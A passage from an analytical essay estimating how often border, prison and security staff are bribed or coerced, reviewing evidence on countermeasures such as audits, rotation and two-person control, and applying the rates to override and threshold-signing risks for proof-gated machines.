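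In the British study, from 2013, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which advised organisations on security, examined 120 insider cases from the public and private sectors. Money was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases, ideology in 20 per cent, and a wish for recognition in 14 per cent. About three-quarters of the insiders had started on their own initiative, and only 6 per cent had joined the organisation intending to betray it. Around two in five had been active for under six months and around one in ten for over five years.

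The two sets of durations are fairly close, given that the British study included leaks and sabotage as well as fraud. Motives are harder to compare. The people in a fraud survey are bound to have wanted money, because the survey only covers cases in which someone took it. ACFE has mostly recorded warning signs rather than motives, and in earlier editions the most common sign was an employee living beyond his means. That sign fits bribery as well as theft, but it wouldn't have identified Teixeira, who is not known to have been paid.

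Neither collection shows what proportion of insiders are compromised. The ACFE cases are ones that investigators closed between January 2024 and September 2025, according to PBMares (2026), and the British researchers also started from known insiders. Calculating a rate would require also counting the honest employees of the same organisations, and the organisations that had no case. ACFE's figure that organisations lose 5 per cent of revenue to fraud each year is what fraud examiners estimate when asked, not a measurement.

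As with Herbig's spies, the durations look shorter than they should, because cases that nobody has detected yet are missing. (The IAEA's database of nuclear incidents has similar gaps.)

### Cases that never reach the count

A corrupt act appears in official figures only if someone notices it, the employer reports it to the police, and prosecutors think they can win. Employers in the ACFE cases dismissed 68 per cent of the fraudsters but referred only 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement. If an employer noticed 40 per cent of its corrupt insiders, referred 54 per cent of those, and half the referrals ended in a charge, court records would show about 11 per cent of its corrupt insiders. The 40 per cent and the half are assumptions for illustration, and the 54 per cent comes from employers who had at least brought in a fraud examiner.

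An employer that quietly dismisses an insider avoids a trial and bad publicity, but the next employer may then hire the same person with a clean record. Intelligence agencies have a further reason to settle cases privately, because a trial of someone who passed on secrets could reveal more secrets. Herbig could include only spies who had become publicly known.

Some cases stay open because nobody can identify the culprit, as at the Belgian reactor Doel 4. In others, investigators have a suspect but no proof. CBP describes a Border Patrol agent whom one source accused of selling information to the Gulf Cartel, a Mexican drug gang. The source then refused to say more, checks on the agent's finances and border crossings found nothing, and CBP took no action. The agent may well have been innocent, but a thorough investigation of a guilty agent who hid the evidence well would have looked much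 the same.

Delay distorts the figures even when investigators eventually succeed. In February 2025, 37 per cent of the open misconduct cases in US federal prisons were at least three years old, GAO (2025) found. GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2025) adds that the bureau's approach to these cases had no milestones. The effect on the bribery figures is dramatic:

| Year the case opened | Share of all cases closed so far | Bribery allegations upheld so far |
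|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 98% | 14 |
| 2018 | 96% | 19 |
| 2019 | 93% | 12 |
| 2020 | 88% | 8 |
| 2021 | 81% | 6 |
| 2022 | 68% | 2 |
| 2023 | 55% | 1 |
| 2024 | 32% | 1 |

The very low recent bribery counts in the last column probably understate the problem, because many cases are still open. Part of the decline could be real, since the 2021 count was less than half the 2017 count even with four-fifths of 2021 cases closed. But bribery cases probably take longer than most because they often go to outside investigators and prosecutors first, so only the oldest two or three years are safe to use. Even recent totals for a single offence are unreliable. The bureau's report gives 5, 6 and 16 in different places for upheld contraband allegations in cases opened in 2024, partly because one of the totals includes a halfway-house worker.

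### Correcting for the undetected

Dividing the known rate by the share of corrupt employees whom investigators find gives the true rate. Suppose there are 20 known cases a year among 60,000 staff, which is close to the CBP figure for 2005 to 2012. The known rate is then 0.03 per cent. If investigators find one corrupt employee in five, there are 100 new ones a year, and the true rate is 0.17 per cent. The true rate is 0.07 per cent if they find one in two, and 0.67 per cent if they find one in 20.

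These are people who turn corrupt in a given year. If each stays active for three years, at any moment about 300 of the 60,000, or 0.5 per cent, are taking bribes. An importer choosing an inspector today cares about that larger number. Published estimates often don't make clear which of the two numbers they measure.

Judicial Watch's *Corruption at Frontline Border Agency Still a Problem Decade After Probe Exposes* reports that CBP once put corruption at a quarter of 1 per cent of its workforce, after a study lasting several years. In a workforce of 60,000, that is 150 people, almost exactly the number arrested or indicted between 2005 and 2012. The study may simply have added up several years of known cases, in which case its figure leaves out undetected corruption.

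James Tomsheck, who used to investigate corruption at CBP, came to believe that 5 to 10 per cent of the workforce was or had been involved in "some form of corruption", and other senior officials put the figure as high as 20 per cent. Harold's *Tracking the growing number of U.S. CBP agents charged with smuggling drugs* takes these estimates from the news site The Intercept. Five to 10 per cent would be 3,000 to 6,000 people, so the 144 known cases would be between one in 21 and one in 42 of those involved. Tomsheck had seen far more evidence than any outsider, but he had also spent years looking at the worst employees, and "some form of corruption" is a loose category. An official advisory panel concluded in 2015 that "the true levels of corruption within CBP are not known", which still seems right.

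### Asking indirectly

Staff won't admit to a crime in an ordinary survey, but a method called randomised response keeps any single answer from incriminating anyone. Each officer rolls a die where nobody else can see it. On a 1 he answers yes, on a 6 he answers no, and on any other number he answers truthfully whether he has smuggled anything in during the past year. Nobody can tell whether an officer who says yes has smuggled something or just rolled a 1, but the overall rate can still be estimated. Suppose 180 of 1,000 officers say yes. About 167 would have rolled a 1, which leaves about 13 yeses among the 667 or so who had to answer truthfully, or 2 per cent.

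Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested randomised response on voters in Mississippi after a referendum related to abortion, comparing the answers with the official result. Direct questions greatly understated the winning "no" vote, apparently because some voters were reluctant to admit to it, and randomised response gave the most accurate estimate. Daniel Gingerich has used the method to ask public employees in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile about corruption.

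For rare crimes, the random error added by the dice is larger than the rate being measured. In the example with 1,000 officers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than 5 per cent. Measuring a rate near 0.17 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point would require surveying more than a million officers, but CBP has only 64,000 employees. Indirect questioning could show whether Tomsheck's figure of 10 per cent is far off, but it couldn't distinguish a rate of 0.03 per cent from one of 0.17 per cent.

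Records are more useful where corruption leaves a pattern. The comparison of brokers and inspectors in Madagascar flagged 10 per cent of declarations without relying on confessions. However, that is a share of declarations rather than inspectors, and a few inspectors can account for most of those flagged.

Investigators can also estimate how many insiders are corrupt by comparing two lists of culprits, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose informants name 20 corrupt officers, random searches catch 15, and three officers appear on both lists. The searches caught three of the informants' 20, or 15 per cent. If the searches caught the same share of all corrupt officers, there are 15 ÷ 0.15 = 100 corrupt officers, of whom the two methods together found 32.

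This estimate depends on the lists being independent. If careless officers are more likely both to attract informants and to fail searches, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. An officer who smuggles once a year for one trusted prisoner may have almost no chance of appearing on either list. Still, an agency that keeps separate records of how it first learned of each case could make this estimate at almost no cost.

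### Offering a bribe and counting who takes it

To measure how often attempted bribes succeed, an agency can have undercover officers offer bribes to employees. Ideally, it would choose the employees at random and record refusals as well as acceptances.

Police forces have come closest to measuring this, usually by testing officers with lost property instead of bribes. In 1973 New York's police department arranged for 51 officers to be handed supposedly lost wallets, and 15 of them (29 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 points) kept the money. It was a bad period for the department, shortly after a commission had exposed widespread corruption. Keeping cash from a stranger's wallet is also easier than joining a conspiracy, so the result is weak evidence of how many officers would have taken a bribe from a trafficker.

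A random test that offers staff bribes needs a large sample if most people refuse. Even if all 300 employees tested refuse, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Staff also learn about the tests and become suspicious of strangers who offer money, which may improve security but means that later tests measure caution as much as honesty.

Most stings aren't random. In Operation Lively Green, FBI agents in Arizona posed as drug traffickers between 2002 and 2004 and paid soldiers, prison officers and other officials to transport cocaine, often in uniform. In August 2002 several of them drove official vehicles, including two military Humvees, to a desert airstrip, unloaded about 60 kg of cocaine from a plane and took it to a hotel in Phoenix. The first 16 people to plead guilty had accepted more than $222,000 and moved some 560 kg, or about $400 per kilo.

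Dozens of people were convicted, but the acceptance rate is unknown because no public count exists of those who refused. Participants brought in friends and colleagues, presumably ones they expected to agree. The agents also offered more runs to people who had already accepted one. The stings on airport workers in Dallas had the same problem.

The results are still useful even though the targets weren't chosen at random, because real traffickers don't choose people at random either. They ask existing contacts who might be short of money, and try somebody else if the first person refuses. A sting that copies this may come closer than a random test to the acceptance rate a criminal would get. It can't show what share of the whole workforce would accept, although prosecutors who quote the number of convictions sometimes leave the impression that it can.

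### A range

Known cases among border and prison staff amount to about 0.01 to 0.2 per cent of employees a year. If investigators find between a tenth and half of the real cases, the true rate is 0.02 to 2 per cent, or one employee in 5,000 to one in 50 each year. The rate would be 0.02 to 0.3 per cent for border staff and 0.3 to 2 per cent for prison staff, though part of that gap reflects different ways of counting.

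The rate for cleared employees is below this range. Even if only one spy in 100 ever became known, it would be 0.004 per cent a year. But most of the 4.2 million cleared employees would not interest a foreign intelligence service, and the rate must be higher among the few hundred who could hand over cipher keys. Nobody has published a count of these few hundred.

The assumption about detection is the weakest part of this estimate. The bottom of the range is fairly safe, because it is only twice the lowest known rate. The top assumes that a tenth of corrupt staff are caught, which nobody has measured. Spread over a ten-year career, Tomsheck's 5 to 10 per cent would mean that 0.5 to 1 per cent of CBP staff turned corrupt each year, and that investigators caught between one in 17 and one in 33 of them. If prisons also caught only one in 30, about 5 per cent of their staff would turn corrupt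 each year.

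## Which countermeasures have been shown to work?

Known bribery cases may fall because staff have become more honest or because they have become better at hiding bribes, so a fall alone doesn't show that a countermeasure works. A convincing test requires a measure of corruption that doesn't depend on catching anyone, and a randomly chosen comparison group. Few studies have both, and the best of them examine village road projects and factory emissions rather than vaults or nuclear plants.

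### Officials who knew an audit was coming

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Local officials could steal from the grant by billing for more material than they used, or for villagers' unpaid work. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before building began that auditors would certainly come.

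To measure theft, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers what they had earned. If a village claimed for 100 truckloads of rock and the samples showed 76, 24 per cent was missing. Olken also built test roads to measure how much material is lost when nobody steals.

About 28 per cent of spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19 per cent in villages that expected one, a reduction of nearly a third. The estimate is somewhat uncertain, because one way of analysing the road data cuts the effect from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the reduction, since villages that auditors visited only after construction improved as much as those they also visited during construction.

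Nearly a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for in villages that were certain to be audited. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which wouldn't convict anyone. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Missing spending fell to about 6 per cent where the village head faced re-election within two years, so audits probably work better when the official has more to lose. Officials facing an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. They may have been replacing one form of corruption with another, although Olken notes that an official who wants a good road might also prefer workers he trusts.

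### Auditors whom the factory couldn't choose

Olken's auditors worked for the government, but companies often choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants more business a reason to report no problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average. For most plants, the required measurements would have cost more than that, so some auditors evidently skipped some of them.

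Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

- Chance decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings.
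- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Most of their figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The plants then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, presumably because the regulator would now find out how much they polluted.

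Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditor's character. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Random assignment would have made that harder, though it wouldn't have stopped him from bribing the assigned auditor.

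The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the factories got all of them together. Some would probably do little alone. For example, central payment wouldn't help much if factories could still pick a lenient auditor. The trial also lasted two years, which didn't give factories much time to start bribing the agency that did the rechecks.

### Pay, monitoring software and tip lines

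Better pay might make staff less tempted by a bribe and more afraid of losing their jobs. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit. Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang compared Ghana's police with other officials on the same West African trucking routes, and found that the police took more from drivers after Ghana doubled their pay in 2010. Governments chose whose pay to raise in both studies, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it suggests that higher pay does little to reduce corruption without supervision.

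Some evidence from restaurants supports using software to monitor for unusual behaviour. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that adopted a program for spotting theft by waiters, such as cancelling a bill after the customer has paid in cash. Detected theft fell by about 22 per cent, and revenue rose. The restaurants adopted the program at different times, which allowed a reasonable comparison.

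Spying may be harder to detect than theft by a waiter, which leaves a pattern in the sales records, because a spy's activity may look like normal work. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams compared ten spies with seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear and radiological sites. Most of the insiders used access they already had for their jobs, so Camp and Williams think tracking anomalies is probably not enough to find them.

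Software that detects unusual activity can help only if it is running. Edward Snowden's site in Hawaii had not yet installed such a program, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018). No public evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether such software prevents bribery or the theft of secrets.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the workplace frauds in the fraud examiners' survey, but we can't tell from that figure how many informants would have told a manager without a tip line. The closest thing to a trial of tip lines is another part of Olken's experiment, in which some villagers received anonymous comment forms and returned them in sealed boxes. Each village produced hundreds of comments, but on average the forms made no measurable difference to missing spending. They did reduce it in some cases when schools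 handed them out without the village government's involvement. Otherwise, local leaders could steer the forms towards their supporters.

Tips help only if someone acts on them. The former wife of Glenn Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union, reported him in 1982, but investigators didn't believe her. According to Camp and Williams, he defected in 1986 after an interview alerted him that investigators suspected him.

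### Rotating officials

Bribery requires trust, because neither side can sue the other for breaking the deal. Employers therefore sometimes rotate staff so that bribers and officials don't get to know each other. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory after the German government decided to rotate officials in sensitive posts.

In his game, a firm can offer an official between 0 and 9 talers, an invented currency, and she receives three times what it pays. She then makes either an honest decision, which gives each player 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which gives the firm 56 and herself 30. A corrupt decision also takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. If she accepts a bribe, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that both players lose everything and have to stop.

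Suppose the firm pays 6 talers, so that the official gets 18. If she does what the firm wants, both end the round with 48 talers, after the firm's 2-taler fee for making an offer. If she takes the money but decides honestly, she ends with 54. She would lose later bribes by cheating the firm if they were paired every round, but not if she had a new partner each time. A firm that realises this may not offer a bribe when partners change.

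Over 30 rounds, random pairing reduced the average bribe by 44 per cent compared with fixed pairs, from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and reduced corrupt decisions by two thirds. The figures for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, but Abbink used the same software and nearly the same instructions.

Rotation works by making officials likely to cheat bribers, so it might fail when officials commit to returning the favour. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had made this commitment in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*. As many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but rotated officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. A gang that can punish an official for breaking a deal, like those in the ports, might get round rotation more easily, but neither experiment included threats.

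Real employers also can't give a firm a new official every time. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, customs services that use rotation move staff between offices at regular intervals. An officer who spends two years in one post has time to form relationships. Randomly assigning each case is closer to Abbink's design. Madagascar's customs service did this, but staff sold ways around the random assignment.

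### Does a second person help?

The laboratory evidence for two-person control, one of the most widely recommended measures against corruption, is poor. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) used a bribery game similar to Abbink's, with either one official or two deciding jointly. The two officials first decided separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they tried again, then exchanged messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

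Schikora found that corrupt deals became more common when two officials had to agree instead of one, even when each received as much as a lone official would have. Had the two decided independently, deals should have become rarer. For example, if a lone official would agree 60 per cent of the time, two would both agree only 36 per cent of the time. The officials' messages to each other suggest that arguments about their own profit displaced arguments about harm to others. Pairs also seem to have understood better than individuals that a briber who gets what he pays for will pay again.

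This is a problem for two-person control, but several features of the game made collusion easier. The same players stayed together for ten rounds, so trust could build. An honest official could block a deal but couldn't report the colleague who wanted it, whereas many banks and nuclear sites would let the second person report the first. The risk of getting caught appeared only as a small fixed cost.

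*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested adding a second person on the briber's side, as if a company needed two signatures to make a payment. Adding that person had no effect on bribes when the players met once, but reduced them when the players met repeatedly. These results don't directly contradict Schikora's, because deciding whether to pay a bribe differs from deciding whether to accept one.

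Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found in 2015 that people lied more in pairs, when both could profit, than they did alone. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a second player, who then rolled and reported too. Both earned money only if the reported numbers matched, and matching sixes paid most. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time, but the pairs reported matches about 82 per cent of the time. People who made both rolls alone reported matches about 55 per cent of the time.

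Supervisors can gain socially by not checking. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) paired people who could cheat on a task with leaders who could verify their reports. Participants thought that leaders who checked less often were more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. The relationship benefited when the cheating helped both the participant and the leader, but not when it came at the leader's expense.

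Evidence on two-person rules from real workplaces consists of individual cases, and it is mixed. According to Camp and Williams, the lack of such a rule contributed to two of the seven nuclear cases, including Leonid Smirnov's theft. In another case, at the Elektrokhimpribor plant in Russia, a production director recruited eight colleagues, including engineers, chemists and finance staff. They siphoned off 5 to 10 per cent of a solution of valuable isotopes and replaced it with distilled water. Others at the plant knew and kept quiet. A second signature also offers little protection when the first signatory is the second's boss; in a third case, the director of a radioisotope factory made his subordinates falsify customs forms.

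Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which groups of insiders committed about 10 per cent of the crimes. In a later study of major heists, groups were more common than lone insiders, which may partly be a sign that two-person control works. If one person can't open the vault, any inside job has to be a conspiracy. A lone insider who can't find a partner never appears in the data, so we can't tell from the 10 per cent figure how many crimes the rule prevented.

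Schikora's and Abbink's results suggest that the second person should come from a different team, be rotated often and unpredictably, and have a safe way to report the first. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

### Students and guards

Most of the players in Abbink's experiment were students, who earned an average of 36 German marks, or about 18 euros. A guard who takes a bribe risks prison, but may also be in debt or afraid for his family. The game's instructions didn't mention bribery, so players may not have felt they were doing anything wrong.

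Students also seem to differ from officials. When Vivi Alatas and colleagues ran a bribery game in Indonesia, public servants tolerated corruption less than students did. The public servants said this was partly because they had seen corruption's effects, though they may also have wanted to impress the researchers.

Cheating on a small task can predict fraud at work. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked government nurses in India to roll dice in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Nurses who reported implausibly high numbers were also more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

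Laboratory games are therefore better evidence of the direction of a rule's effect than of its size. Abbink's result is a good reason to expect rotation to weaken trust between strangers in a port office, but the 44 per cent figure applies only to his game. Schikora's result also deserves to be taken seriously, but it doesn't justify assuming that two guards are worse than one.

### Searching for rare spies

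Employers can also test staff for corruption, but when few are corrupt, most of the people who fail can be honest even if the test is usually right. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the US National Academies, shows this for the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In its example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and examiners set the pass mark so that eight of the ten fail. Even if the polygraph is more accurate than in a typical laboratory study, about 16 per cent of the honest employees (1,598 people) also fail. Only eight of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about one in 200.

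With a more lenient pass mark, only 39 honest employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. That might be worse than having no test if managers then trusted those spies more. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests.

The same test would be more useful where corruption is common. If 500 of 10,000 prison officers were smuggling, 400 of them would fail, along with 1,520 honest officers, so about one in five of those who failed would be guilty. Investigating those 1,920 people would be more useful to a prison than investigating 1,606 would be to an intelligence agency, but it would still be unfair to dismiss anyone because of the result.

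Supporters of the polygraph say that it leads people to confess and deters dishonest applicants. It may do both, but the National Academies found little evidence of how large these benefits are. US Customs and Border Protection has tested all applicants for law-enforcement posts since 2013, and its known corruption arrests were lower in 2021 and 2022 than before 2012. This fits the supporters' claim, but the agency's definitions, staff and investigations also changed in those years.

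Background checks have even less evidence behind them, because employers seldom hire the people they reject and so rarely learn how they would have behaved. Camp and Williams found failed background investigations in four of their ten spy cases. Investigators had missed drug use, false educational records and criminal convictions. Souther's girlfriend compared her interview about his Top Secret clearance to one for a job at the discount store Kmart. Better investigators could have prevented some of these mistakes.

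A security check cannot find motives that develop later. Ilyass Boughalab passed one in 2009 and worked in a vital area of the Belgian nuclear plant Doel 4. In late 2012 he left to fight for terrorists in Syria, according to Bunn and Sagan. Nobody has established a connection between him and the 2014 sabotage at the plant. The United States has now largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records. This should reveal an arrest or a bankruptcy sooner. Nobody has published a controlled comparison showing that continuous vetting reduces espionage, and it shares the polygraph's problem with false alarms, since most people with debts never sell a secret.

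### Ten lessons from failures

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from past failures. They warn managers not to assume that their own staff are loyal, that background checks solve the problem, that colleagues will report warning signs, that conspiracies are impossible or that people follow the rules. They also warn against relying on a single defence, ignoring disgruntled employees, forgetting that insiders know the defences, looking only for deliberate malice, and neglecting plans to limit the damage when prevention fails.

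The warning against relying on a single defence has the strongest support, because researchers tested one such defence, seals meant to show whether someone had opened a container. They defeated all 120 types they examined in ways that the usual inspections would miss. This took about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware shop.

Other lessons come from individual cases. A Russian nuclear institute had two radiation detectors outside its vault, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, a neighbouring building made medical isotopes and released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff switched that detector off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Any insider would have known that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday. At Y-12, an American site that stores bomb-grade uranium, managers from the contractor Wackenhut told guards up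 to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target, and the guards scored "outstanding".

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the culprits had already worried supervisors or colleagues, and 92 per cent had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion. These figures are of limited use for predicting sabotage because the study covered only saboteurs. If a tenth of a firm's 10,000 employees suffer a setback and one of them turns to sabotage, looking for setbacks would narrow the search only to 1,000 people. Treating those people well is cheap and worthwhile anyway, so the advice to do so doesn't depend on predicting who will do harm.

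### When extra guards make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2004 article that adding guards to a nuclear site can reduce its security. Each new guard is another possible insider threat. People also do less when they expect others to do the work, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

How adding guards affects the risk of corruption depends on what each guard can do alone. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt and any one of them can let thieves in, the risk is about 5 per cent with five guards and 18 per cent with 20. If two particular guards must both agree to let thieves in, the risk is 0.01 per cent, assuming that neither influences the other.

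The assassination of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, is an extreme example. After threats against her in 1984, her security service added guards, mainly to stop an attack from outside. That October, two of her bodyguards killed her, one a favourite of hers and the other newly added. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That share is strikingly high, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the staff were guards.

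A psychology experiment supports Sagan's point about relying on others. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each independently have a 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent (1 − 0.69⁵), so the four extra listeners would not have made help more likely. Later research found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies, which is somewhat reassuring about guards.

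Todd La Porte and other researchers who study unusually reliable organisations take a more favourable view of redundancy. On aircraft carriers and in air-traffic control, they saw people with overlapping duties catch each other's mistakes. But those people mostly want to prevent accidents, whereas a corrupt guard wants the check to fail and may know exactly how his colleagues carry it out.

Another reply is that extra protection need not mean more guards of the same kind. Camp and Williams report that a radiation detector at a Los Alamos exit caught a technician, Alex Maestas, trying to leave with a 50-gram piece of gold contaminated with plutonium. A guard may skip a search because he assumes someone else has done it, but a detector doesn't have this weakness. Sagan and Bunn recommend layers of this kind, and Sagan's argument applies better to giving more people the power to open the same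 door.

### Measures without a controlled test

Several common measures seem never to have had a controlled test of whether they reduce the bribery or coercion of insiders in real workplaces:

- two-person control and threshold approval
- background checks, reinvestigation and continuous vetting
- confidential tip lines for staff
- monitoring software for people who handle secrets
- time locks and duress codes as a defence against kidnapping
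- extra guards, and full searches of prison or airport staff.

Part of the reason is that proven cases are rare. US federal prisons uphold about 16 bribery allegations a year. If the prison service introduced a new measure in half its prisons and it halved bribery there, we would expect four cases in those prisons after a year and eight in the others. Even if the measure did nothing, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about one time in five. A trial would have to run for several years, or measure something that can be observed more often than proven bribery, such as the price of a smuggled phone. Attacks on families or cipher keys are so rare that no single employer could test its defences against them in this way.

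## What do these rates imply for proof-gated machines?

Nobody has tested two-person control or threshold approval against real bribers, so anyone designing a proof-gated machine has to estimate how well such rules work. Suppose 500 people can override the machine, and each year 0.1 per cent of them take a bribe or give in to a threat. Both figures are assumptions, though the second falls within the 0.02 to 2 per cent a year estimated earlier for border and prison staff.

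If each of the 500 can act alone, the chance that at least one becomes compromised in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. If they instead work in 250 fixed pairs in which both members must approve, the chance that any pair fails is 0.025 per cent. This assumes that the two members become compromised independently of each other, which gives each pair a one in a million chance of failing.

Colleagues don't act independently, and in one laboratory game two officials deciding together took bribes more readily than one deciding alone. Suppose a compromised person persuades their partner one time in ten. Each year about 0.2 per cent of pairs will have a compromised member, and a tenth of those pairs will fail. With 250 pairs, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5 per cent. That is an eighth of the risk without pairs, but some 200 times the risk if the members of each pair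 acted independently.

| Who can approve an override | 0.02% compromised a year | 0.1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 500 people | 9.5% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| Any two of the 500 | 0.5% | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 250 fixed pairs, independent | 0.001% | 0.025% | 9.5% |
| 250 fixed pairs, one partner in ten won over | 1% | 5% | 66% |

In the second row, any two authorised people are enough, which suits shift work. This arrangement is much weaker than fixed independent pairs, because a briber who has bought any two people on the list can introduce them to each other.

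Giving fewer people the override may help more than requiring people to act in pairs. If only 20 people had it and each could act alone, the risk would be 2 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent for 250 pairs whose members influence each other. But bribers would concentrate on those 20, and the advantage would disappear if that made each of them two and a half times as likely to be compromised.

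### Five signatures out of seven

Changes to the machine's rules might need signatures from five of seven signers. If each signer has the same 0.1 per cent chance of turning corrupt in a year, independently of the others, the chance that five or more do so in the same year is about two in 100 trillion. That figure is not credible because all seven might use the same model of signing device or answer to the same minister, and one flaw or one order could then compromise them together. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 a year, it accounts for practically all the risk, and adding an eighth signer with the same device and the same minister would not reduce it.

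Signers can also recruit each other. The chance that at least one of the seven turns corrupt in a year is 0.7 per cent. If a corrupt signer approaches the other six and each agrees one time in ten, the chance of getting the four extra signatures is about 0.13 per cent, so the overall risk is roughly one in 110,000 a year. If each agrees half the time, perhaps because the first signer is their boss, the overall risk is about one in 400 a year.

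A threshold also determines how many people a briber needs to stop an update. With five signatures required out of seven, three people who refuse can block an urgent correction, and a bribed refusal looks like caution. If k of n signers must approve, a briber needs k of them to pass a bad update and n − k + 1 to block a good one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of signers, making one kind of corruption harder makes the other easier.

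### The price of a partner's silence

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the owner doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the job is easy, which would lead the owner to pay the worker less. The supervisor can't forge this evidence but can hide it, so the worker offers the supervisor a share of the extra pay to keep it hidden. Tirole showed that the owner loses nothing by choosing contracts that prevent such deals. These contracts pay the supervisor at least as much for handing over the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

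For an override, this means an insider who expects $1 million from a briber can offer a partner nearly all of it. To compete on money alone, the employer would have to pay about $1 million for a report. The reward could be smaller if the partner fears prison, but it would have to be larger if the partner expects nobody to act on the report.

Adding signers reduces the reward needed to get one of them to report a bribe. If a briber has $10 million to divide among five signers, at least one will get no more than $2 million, and a slightly larger reward for the first report should tempt that person. Each signer also has to worry that another will report first.

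Tirole's assumption that nobody can forge evidence is the weak point. Two friends could stage a bribe offer and split the reward, so the employer would have to require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a payment that investigators can trace to an outsider. Rewards are also little use against threats. The two officials in the Northern Bank robbery are unlikely to have traded their families' safety for money.

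### Asking one person after another

So far the compromise rate has been fixed, but a briber who has picked a machine will keep approaching insiders until one accepts or reports the approach. Suppose 5 per cent of insiders accept, 50 per cent report the approach, and 45 per cent refuse without reporting it. Those who refuse quietly don't affect the outcome, because the briber moves on to someone else. The chance that an acceptance comes before the first report is 5 ÷ (5 + 50), or about 9 per cent. If only 5 per cent report, the chance is 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or one half.

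Reporting matters even more when the briber needs several people:

| People the briber needs | Success if 50% report | Success if 5% report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 3% |

(The table assumes that there are plenty of people to ask and that those who accept stay quiet.)

In this model, threshold approval is a strong defence where staff report approaches and a mediocre one where they don't. Nobody has measured either share among real insiders. The Jack Teixeira case is discouraging, because three people at his Massachusetts air base withheld what they knew about him even though nobody was paying or threatening them.

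The model also assumes that a report ends the attempt. If investigators warn the staff but never find the briber, he can wait and start again under another name. Ten such attempts, each with a 9 per cent chance of success, give him a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Rare overrides and routine work

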